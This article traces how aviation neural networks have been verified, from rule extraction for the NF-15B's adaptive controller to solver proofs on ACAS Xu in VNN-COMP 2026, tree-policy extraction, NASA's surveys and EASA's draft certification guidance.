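| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
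| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (second version) | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The last counterexample exposed a real fault: the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain it. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, so the solver confirmed a known fault.

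The 35 violations of the second property turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may advise another turn even when the intruder is far away. The engineers learned from the solver's answers that the requirement was wrong.

Those times are now out of date. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ran 13 tools on the same ten properties, split into 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools answered all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. This settled every question that Reluplex had left open.

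The first 45 questions appear to test the first property in the table, once for each network. PyRAT, one of the three tools, took less than three seconds on each question, not counting start-up. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the networks where it succeeded. PyRAT was faster partly because it had a graphics processor.

### Larger networks and whole control loops

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved all 18 properties of the largest network, VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

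Those properties are much narrower than the ones for ACAS Xu, which cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed. Each image property concerns small changes to the pixels of one image, and some allow only a single pixel to change. A proof for one image does not apply to other images.

Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. Two vision transformers had only about 70,000 parameters each, yet α,β-CROWN answered 123 of 200 questions about them. The organisers of that test had already removed the questions that a simpler method could prove. A set of traffic sign networks with up to 1.8 million parameters yielded 36 counterexamples and no proofs.

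Two of the other tests are closer to the F-15's problems. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict how long a mechanical part will last. Some of the requirements have the form "if the inputs are in these ranges, the prediction is in that range". The interval rules extracted from the DCS have the same form, but here engineers wrote the statements first and solvers checked the networks against them. Seven tools solved all 62 verification problems.

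The second test concerns stability, which rules about a network's outputs cannot express. It joins a network that controls a small quadrotor to another that approximates how the quadrotor moves. Solvers checked whether an energy-like quantity, called a Lyapunov function, always falls as the vehicle returns to its target. Two tools solved all 80 problems, proving the property in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. A similar check on an aircraft would require a network that models its motion, and the proof would apply to the real aircraft only to the extent that the model was accurate.

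### Trusting the solver

When engineers verify the network directly, they don't need to check that extracted rules match it, but they have to trust the solver. They can easily check a counterexample by running the network, but proofs are harder to check, and a faulty solver can report that it has proved a requirement when it hasn't.

Verification tools sometimes give wrong answers. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Agate had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples.

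The competition usually catches a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. No other tool contradicted it, but the test's organisers had removed questions with easily found counterexamples. A false proof would therefore probably have gone unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

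Rounding errors are another problem. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee correct results. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would also make it less important who wrote the solver. A team used the AI coding tool Claude Code for two months to build Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the main track.

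### Rules about neurons inside the network

Solvers also gave rule extraction a new role. Prophecy, a method from researchers at NASA Ames and elsewhere, extracts rules about which neurons inside a network are on or off. One such rule for the two-neuron network above is "if $h_1$ is off, the output is at most zero", which is always true because only $h_1$ can raise the output.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the main procedure.

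1. Run the network on many inputs. For each, record which neurons in one layer are on and whether the output has the property of interest.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the property from the neurons' states. Each path that leads only to inputs with the property becomes a candidate rule.
3. Ask a solver to prove that every possible input with that pattern has the property.
4. If the proof fails, add conditions for any neurons that had the same state in all the recorded inputs that fit the pattern. If that fails too, fix the whole layer to match a single input.

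They tried it on one ACAS Xu network with 384,221 recorded inputs. The tree learning produced 25 patterns in less than five minutes. One pattern in the fifth layer implied "clear of conflict" and matched 109,417 inputs, or 28% of the data. The solver proved a version of this pattern within five minutes, but only after two rounds of added conditions. The 28% figure is for the original pattern, and the proved version may cover fewer inputs.

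Rules about the aircraft's actual situation covered far fewer inputs. Gopinath and colleagues derived 3,600 rules about the network's inputs from the inputs that fitted the pattern. Each rule had slanted borders, like the exact rules for a DCS. The solver proved all of them, taking about a minute for each. Together they covered 5,532 recorded inputs, or about one and a half per rule.

The patterns were more useful as intermediate steps in a proof. One requirement was that the network advise "clear of conflict" throughout a certain region of distant encounters. Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove this directly. Using a pattern, it took seven minutes, five to prove that the pattern implies the advisory and two to prove that every input in the region fits the pattern. For two harder requirements, no single pattern covered the whole region, and the group had to divide the proofs into parts.

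The pattern in the seven-minute proof fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons as on or off. A list of those settings helps a solver, but a reviewer would learn little from it. The time saved also matters less now that solvers take under two minutes on the standard ACAS Xu questions.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents the method as a finished tool and applies it to a network that reads handwritten digits. A rule for the digit 5 covered 81% of the training images of that digit, and a solver took 15 seconds to prove a version of the rule limited to the range of values seen in those images. However, the rule's conditions concern a layer with ten neurons, which appears to be the output layer, with one score per digit. If so, the rule mostly requires the score for 5 to be high and the other scores to be low.

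A rule for the digit 2, taken from an earlier layer, covered 16% of that digit's training images. In 20 minutes, the solver proved that the network would not classify any input satisfying the rule as one of six other digits, but it ran out of time on the remaining three.

When a proof fails, the tool narrows the rule and tries again. In the last step, the rule covers a single image and the proof always succeeds, so a report that the tool "proved a rule" means little unless it also states the rule's coverage.

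The method did much worse on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Gopinath and colleagues looked for rules that predict whether CLIP will classify a picture of a car or truck correctly. They had 497 images and 263,168 neuron values for each, and they did not attempt a proof. One rule for correct answers was right on every training image it covered, but on only 67.0% of the test images it covered. The published percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, or 67.1%, so the rule did not help predict whether CLIP would be right.

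### Flying the rules in the network's place

Extracted rules don't have to match the network if they replace it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, which turns a trained controller into a decision tree that engineers can verify and then use in its place. *MAVIPER* (2022) explains how VIPER works.

1. Let the latest tree control the simulated system, and record the situations that arise. (In the first round, the network is in control.)
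2. Label each situation with the action the network would have chosen, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample that favours situations where a wrong action would cost the most.
4. Train a new tree on the sample, and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

The first step matters because a tree's mistakes can lead to situations the network would never have got into. The third uses the weight

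$$V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the value the network's own behaviour would achieve from situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the value if the controller takes action $a$ first. Suppose the best and worst actions are worth 10 and 9.5 in one situation, and 10 and 2 in another. The weights are 0.5 and 8, so the second situation is 16 times as likely to enter the sample. TREPAN, by contrast, extends its tree where the tree and the network disagree most often, whatever the disagreement costs.

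Each leaf of the finished tree represents a box of inputs and assigns it one advisory. The boxes fill the input space without gaps or overlaps, unlike the boxes drawn around the F-15's training data. To check that the tree never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, a program only needs to compare the boxes for that advisory with the region the requirement covers. With 1,000 boxes and five inputs, that takes at most 5,000 range comparisons.

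But the tree is a new controller, and engineers have to show that it flies as well as the network. A close imitation may need a very large tree, because the tree's box-shaped regions fit slanted borders poorly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those of an earlier imitation method, but still larger than their performance requires. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot follow the deep trees VIPER grows, even though each decision has an explicit rule. A program can still verify such a tree, so its depth is a problem only if a person has to review it by reading.

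VIPER also requires a fixed list of actions. It could in principle imitate an ACAS Xu network, which chooses among five advisories, but not the F-15's pre-trained network, which produced 26 continuous values.

The approaches leave engineers with different gaps when they check the same requirement.

| Approach | What the program checks | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verification | The network | The solver |
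| Prophecy | The network, in two steps joined by a pattern | The solver, or inputs that fit no proved pattern |
| VIPER | The tree that replaces the network | The tree's performance as a controller |
| Interval rules from a DCS | The rules | The match between the rules and the network |

### Finding what nobody specified

In all four approaches, somebody has to write the requirement first. A reviewer who reads extracted rules might notice behaviour that nobody had thought to ask about, and this is the best remaining argument for readable rules.

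The ACAS Xu study offers some support. Gopinath and colleagues used linear programming to fit boxes inside the regions described by their patterns, and experts on the system confirmed several of the resulting statements as valid properties. The experts also called one finding new. When an intruder is directly behind the aircraft, at one particular distance and heading, the network advises "clear of conflict" regardless of either aircraft's speed. Towell and Shavlik's rules for DNA had similarly shown that a network ignored a whole group of biological conditions.

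These findings are narrow, however. The new property fixes three of the five inputs at single values, and one of the published boxes allows only one heading and one speed for the intruder. The findings also describe correct behaviour, so they don't show that reading rules uncovers faults. In the F-15 work, Darrah and colleagues reported no violation found using their rules.

Direct verification can also produce surprises, as when the 35 violations showed that a requirement was wrong. But it checks only the requirements that someone has written. The 2026 competition added 50 questions about monotonicity, or required trends, to the ACAS Xu networks that researchers had been verifying since 2017. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. These violations were found because someone wrote a new kind of requirement, not because anyone had read extracted rules. The organisers had not yet published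 a description of the questions, so it isn't clear whether any of the violations would endanger an aircraft.

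## Why the work faded

Katz and colleagues published the Reluplex solver in 2017, six years after the West Virginia group last described its planned rule extraction tool. Solvers came too late to have ended the work, though they may have discouraged people from reviving it.

### What stopped and what continued

| Year | Rules from the DCS | Flight programme and other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | | The pre-trained network flies; Zakrzewski files a patent on derivative bounds |
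| 2002 | | Schumann describes sensitivity analysis in NASA's report |
| 2003 | | The DCS flies without acting on the controls |
| 2004 | Interval rules | |
| 2005 | Exact rules; the argument that rule extraction is a formal method | A NASA survey covers rule extraction for fixed networks only |
| 2006 | A book with a chapter on rule extraction | The second-generation network flies |
| 2007 | Guidance for reviewers | |
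| 2010 | Sheikhan and Khalili apply the 2004 algorithm to computer attacks | The Ames group finds a fault in an F-15 model by simulation |
| 2011 | A chapter on the planned tool | |
| 2017 | | Reluplex |
| 2019 | Elsarrar's dissertation | Prophecy |

After the exact rules of 2005, the group turned to publishing surveys, guidance and plans. The 2007 guidance is the last of these publications known to have been supported by a NASA contract. It is unclear whether Prologic finished its feasibility study or what became of the Institute for Scientific Research. Another Fairmont organisation, the West Virginia High Technology Consortium Foundation, stayed in the flight project. Larson and colleagues report that it built the processor that ran the second-generation networks.

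Few people took up the work. In 2024, 13 years after *Rule Extraction to Understand Changes in an Adaptive System* came out, the publisher's page for the chapter showed one citation. That count comes from Crossref, which misses references that publishers don't register, but even several times as many would be very few. The known later uses of the algorithm were on computer attacks, forest fires and county death rates, not aircraft.

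The idea that engineers could approve a flight network by reading rules extracted from it faded. Researchers continued to work on rule extraction more broadly, in methods such as VIPER and Prophecy, and on sensitivity analysis, in the form of Lipschitz bounds.

### A second-generation network without cells

The DCS stored corrections to the aircraft's derivatives. The second-generation networks did not use the derivatives. They learned from the difference between the aircraft's motion and that of a reference model with good handling, and used it to compute a correction $U_{ad}$ to the command that the controller was about to carry out.

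Larson and colleagues describe these as sigma-pi networks, which multiply inputs together and add up the products:

$$U_{ad}=\sum_i W_i\,B_i$$

The $W_i$ are the weights. Each $B_i$ is a product of inputs, one from each of several groups. In an invented example where $q$ is pitch rate and $\alpha$ is angle of attack, the groups $(1, q)$ and $(1, \alpha)$ give the four products $1$, $\alpha$, $q$ and $q\alpha$. Three groups of four inputs would give 64 products.

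A sigma-pi network does not assign each input to a nearest neuron, so it has no cells. The interval rules and the exact rules both describe cells, so neither applies to a sigma-pi network.

The version that flew was simpler still. Bosworth explains in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that engineers removed the multiplication between inputs, which left a weighted sum with seven weights for pitch. Three of them adjusted the controller's existing gains on the pilot's command, the pitch error and the accumulated error. Two compensated for effects from the roll and yaw axes, one was a constant, and one added a response to angle of attack.

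For a network like this, the Jacobian needs no calculation:

$$\frac{\partial U_{ad}}{\partial x_i}=W_i$$

Bosworth's reasons for the simplification include easier sensitivity analysis, faster learning, and smaller disturbances while the network learned. The software also limited the size of each weight, which automatically set upper limits on the network's sensitivity. Sensitivity analysis thus influenced the design of a network that flew, which nobody has shown for rule extraction.

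The change also removed much of the reason for extracting rules. A control engineer knows what a larger gain on pitch error does to an aircraft, so they can understand seven labelled weights without converting them to rules.

The dates fit this explanation fairly well. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, who tested the second-generation controller in simulation, cite work on controllers of this type from 1998 and 2000, so an alternative existed before anyone extracted rules from the DCS. But after the 2003 flights the project still planned to let the DCS act on the controls, which suggests that its replacement was not yet certain. The new design also took away only the group's test case, and the group could still have used its algorithm on a DCS in another aircraft if another project had wanted one.

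### Evidence that holds while a network learns

The second-generation software could update its weights 80 times a second. To keep the weights from changing with every small error, engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator without failures, recorded the errors, and had the network ignore any smaller than 120% of those recorded. Even so, Bosworth reports that continued manoeuvring after a simulated failure in flight kept changing the weights. A printed list of rules or weights would have been out of date almost immediately.

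NASA's engineers therefore looked for evidence that would remain valid while the weights changed. Larson and colleagues give the learning rule as

$$\dot W=-G\,\bigl(Z\,B+L\,|Z|\,W\bigr)$$

where $\dot W$ is the rate at which a weight changes, $Z$ is a signal calculated from the aircraft's errors, $G$ sets the speed of learning, and $L$ is a constant that restrains the weights. Suppose that $B$ always stays between −1 and 1 and that $L$ is 0.5. If $W$ rises above 2, then $L|Z|W$ is larger than $ZB$ can be in either direction, so the bracket is positive and $W$ falls. Below −2, the same argument makes it rise. The weight can never leave the range from −2 to 2 if it starts inside, whatever failure has occurred and whatever the network has learned. (This ignores overshoot from the software's finite time steps.)

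A full stability proof also has to cover the aircraft's errors. Larson and colleagues report one that uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity, to guarantee that both the errors and the weights stay bounded. A bounded error can still be large enough to lose the aircraft, and Jacklin and colleagues point out that such proofs are seriously limited because the theory doesn't give the size of the error bound or the time needed to reach it.

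In-flight monitoring was meant to cover some of what the proofs left unresolved. The Confidence Tool, developed at NASA Ames, treats the weights as uncertain and calculates a range for the network's output while the network learns. Gupta and colleagues tried it in a simulation at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, a condition that none of the three printed DCS rules covers. The range was narrow at first, widened sharply after a canard failed, and narrowed again as the network adapted. But a narrow range shows only that the network has settled, and Jacklin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool cannot distinguish the best set of weights from one that is merely better than nearby sets.

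Other monitors did not use the network's state. Larson and colleagues considered a case in which the network suddenly commanded a violent pitch-up. The existing monitor switched the network off at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. They added a "floating limiter" to the flight control computers, and the peak in the same case fell to about 2.3 g. Extracted rules could not have provided that protection, because a reviewer reads them before or after a flight.

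### What NASA's own surveys recommended

The survey by Jacklin and colleagues, from about 2005, covers code analysis, stability proofs, simulation, model checking, automatic code generation and in-flight monitoring, with a short passage on rule extraction near the end. It names four extraction methods, none of them from West Virginia, and recommends them only for networks with fixed weights. Jacklin and colleagues call the approach "not useful" for networks that learn in operation, and they do not discuss the West Virginia group's suggestion of repeating the extraction as the network changes.

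Their case for fixed networks is also weak. They propose collecting data while the network is in service to check whether the rules still describe it, and they treat a good match as assurance that training found the best possible solution. But rules can match a bad network perfectly. For example, the rule "the output is zero" has 100% fidelity to a useless network that always outputs zero.

*Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification* (Jacklin, 2006), a set of 36 slides, was a little more favourable. Part of one slide presents rule extraction as a safety wrapper that had been "shown useful for pre-trained neural networks". The closing summary omits it and describes simulation as the backbone of verification. The group's F-15 rules came from the DCS, which learned in flight, so NASA's researchers were recommending the method for pre-trained networks when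 the F-15 project had no published example of its use on one.

The 2007 guidance covers rule extraction as a separate topic, which shows that NASA as a whole had not rejected the method. But this is weak evidence of demand, because the people who developed the method also helped write the guidance.

The 2005 survey does not mention sensitivity analysis of a network's outputs, although its co-author Schumann had described the method in the 2002 report. The closest thing in the survey is RASCLE, a simulation tool that varies the settings of a complete control system and follows the direction in which stability falls fastest. It applies the idea of a derivative to the whole aircraft. The Ames group's 2010 study of the F-15 model also focused on the whole aircraft.

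### Whether the money ran out

The end of the flight programme cannot have started the decline. Larson and colleagues describe the flight research as ongoing, and Bosworth lists tests that pilots had not yet flown with the second-generation network. The West Virginia group had already published its interval and exact rules before that network flew in 2006.

As a small institute that depended on a NASA grant, the group could have lost its funding while the flights continued. If it did, the reason may have been the change of network, because a project that no longer planned to fly a DCS had little reason to pay for rules about one. The group's turn towards guidance also fits its contract with NASA's verification facility, which called for a guide rather than better algorithms. The technical papers can't distinguish between these two explanations, but grant records might.

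### Fidelity, network size and solvers

The conflict between exact rules and readable ones was a good reason to stop, but it is harder to show that anyone stopped because of it. The group had warned of the conflict in 2004 and had an example of each kind of rule by 2005, just before its publications changed direction. However, Jacklin and colleagues object to rule extraction because networks learn, and do not mention low fidelity or long rules. The group was also still proposing a tool in 2011.

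The rise of deep networks could reasonably explain why the work was not revived, but it poorly explains the decline, because deep networks became dominant in the 2010s, after the group's main papers. The F-15 project had meanwhile moved from the DCS to an even simpler network. Some later aircraft networks were also small, including those for ACAS Xu, yet researchers checked the ACAS Xu networks mainly with solvers rather than by reading rules.

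Direct verification predates the solvers of 2017. Zakrzewski's patent application dates from 1999, before the West Virginia work began. There is little sign that it made that work unnecessary, though in principle it could have. The application's derivative bounds did not apply to a DCS that was still learning, and the 2005 survey doesn't discuss them.

Solvers are more relevant to what happened later. When researchers at NASA Ames returned to rule extraction with Prophecy in 2019, they used a solver to prove that each rule held for the network. After that, anyone reviving the DCS work would have had to explain why engineers should accept rules that had not been proved.

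### What aviation regulators ask for in 2026

Regulators have not solved the problem that the F-15's reviewers faced. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) concedes that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking down its requirements. It proposes collecting several kinds of evidence, most of which do not involve reading the network.

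Explanations are part of that evidence. EASA wants users, organisations and authorities to have the information they need to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as the safety and operational context requires. Extracted rules could supply some of this information, but so could a plain statement of where the system works and where it doesn't. EASA's paper does not mention extracted rules.

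The paper also expects applicants to show that a model generalises (works on inputs outside its training data) and is robust. Robustness usually includes keeping outputs stable when inputs change slightly, so a Lipschitz bound or a solver's proof would be relevant evidence. The paper doesn't require either method or set a numerical limit on how much an output may change.

Much of the rest concerns data. EASA asks how developers selected and labelled their data, whether the data represent real operations, and how operators will notice if performance gets worse in service. Such questions might have exposed the F-15's nozzle mistake. EASA also states that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it, which is almost the opposite of Zakrzewski's argument that a proof about the finished network makes its training irrelevant. Each position is reasonable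 for a different kind of network. Zakrzewski's fuel network had a table to copy. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) considers applications such as seeing in poor visibility, where a network learns its function from data because conventional engineering cannot readily provide it.

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed specifications on 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet responded to them in September. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules.

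In June, EASA (2026) released the latest draft of a separate concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the agency's guidance to reinforcement learning, automation with no person present, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or logic. The new guidance therefore covers rules as a kind of system that needs approval, not as a way to review a neural network.

The aircraft industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe. According to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the committee began work in 2019 and published a statement of concerns in 2021 and a taxonomy in 2024. Its main document, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, will cover the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation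 for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025.

The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's listings show the standard as a draft, with a target of 30 June 2026 in one place and 31 December 2026 in another, so any requirements for explanations or stable outputs are not yet settled. Zakrzewski, who developed proofs for small flight networks around 2000, is helping to write the standard as secretary of the European working group.

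In the United States, too, it remains uncertain how to certify airborne AI and machine learning systems with confidence. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, describes this uncertainty and evaluates current verification and validation methods for uses that include autonomous flight control.
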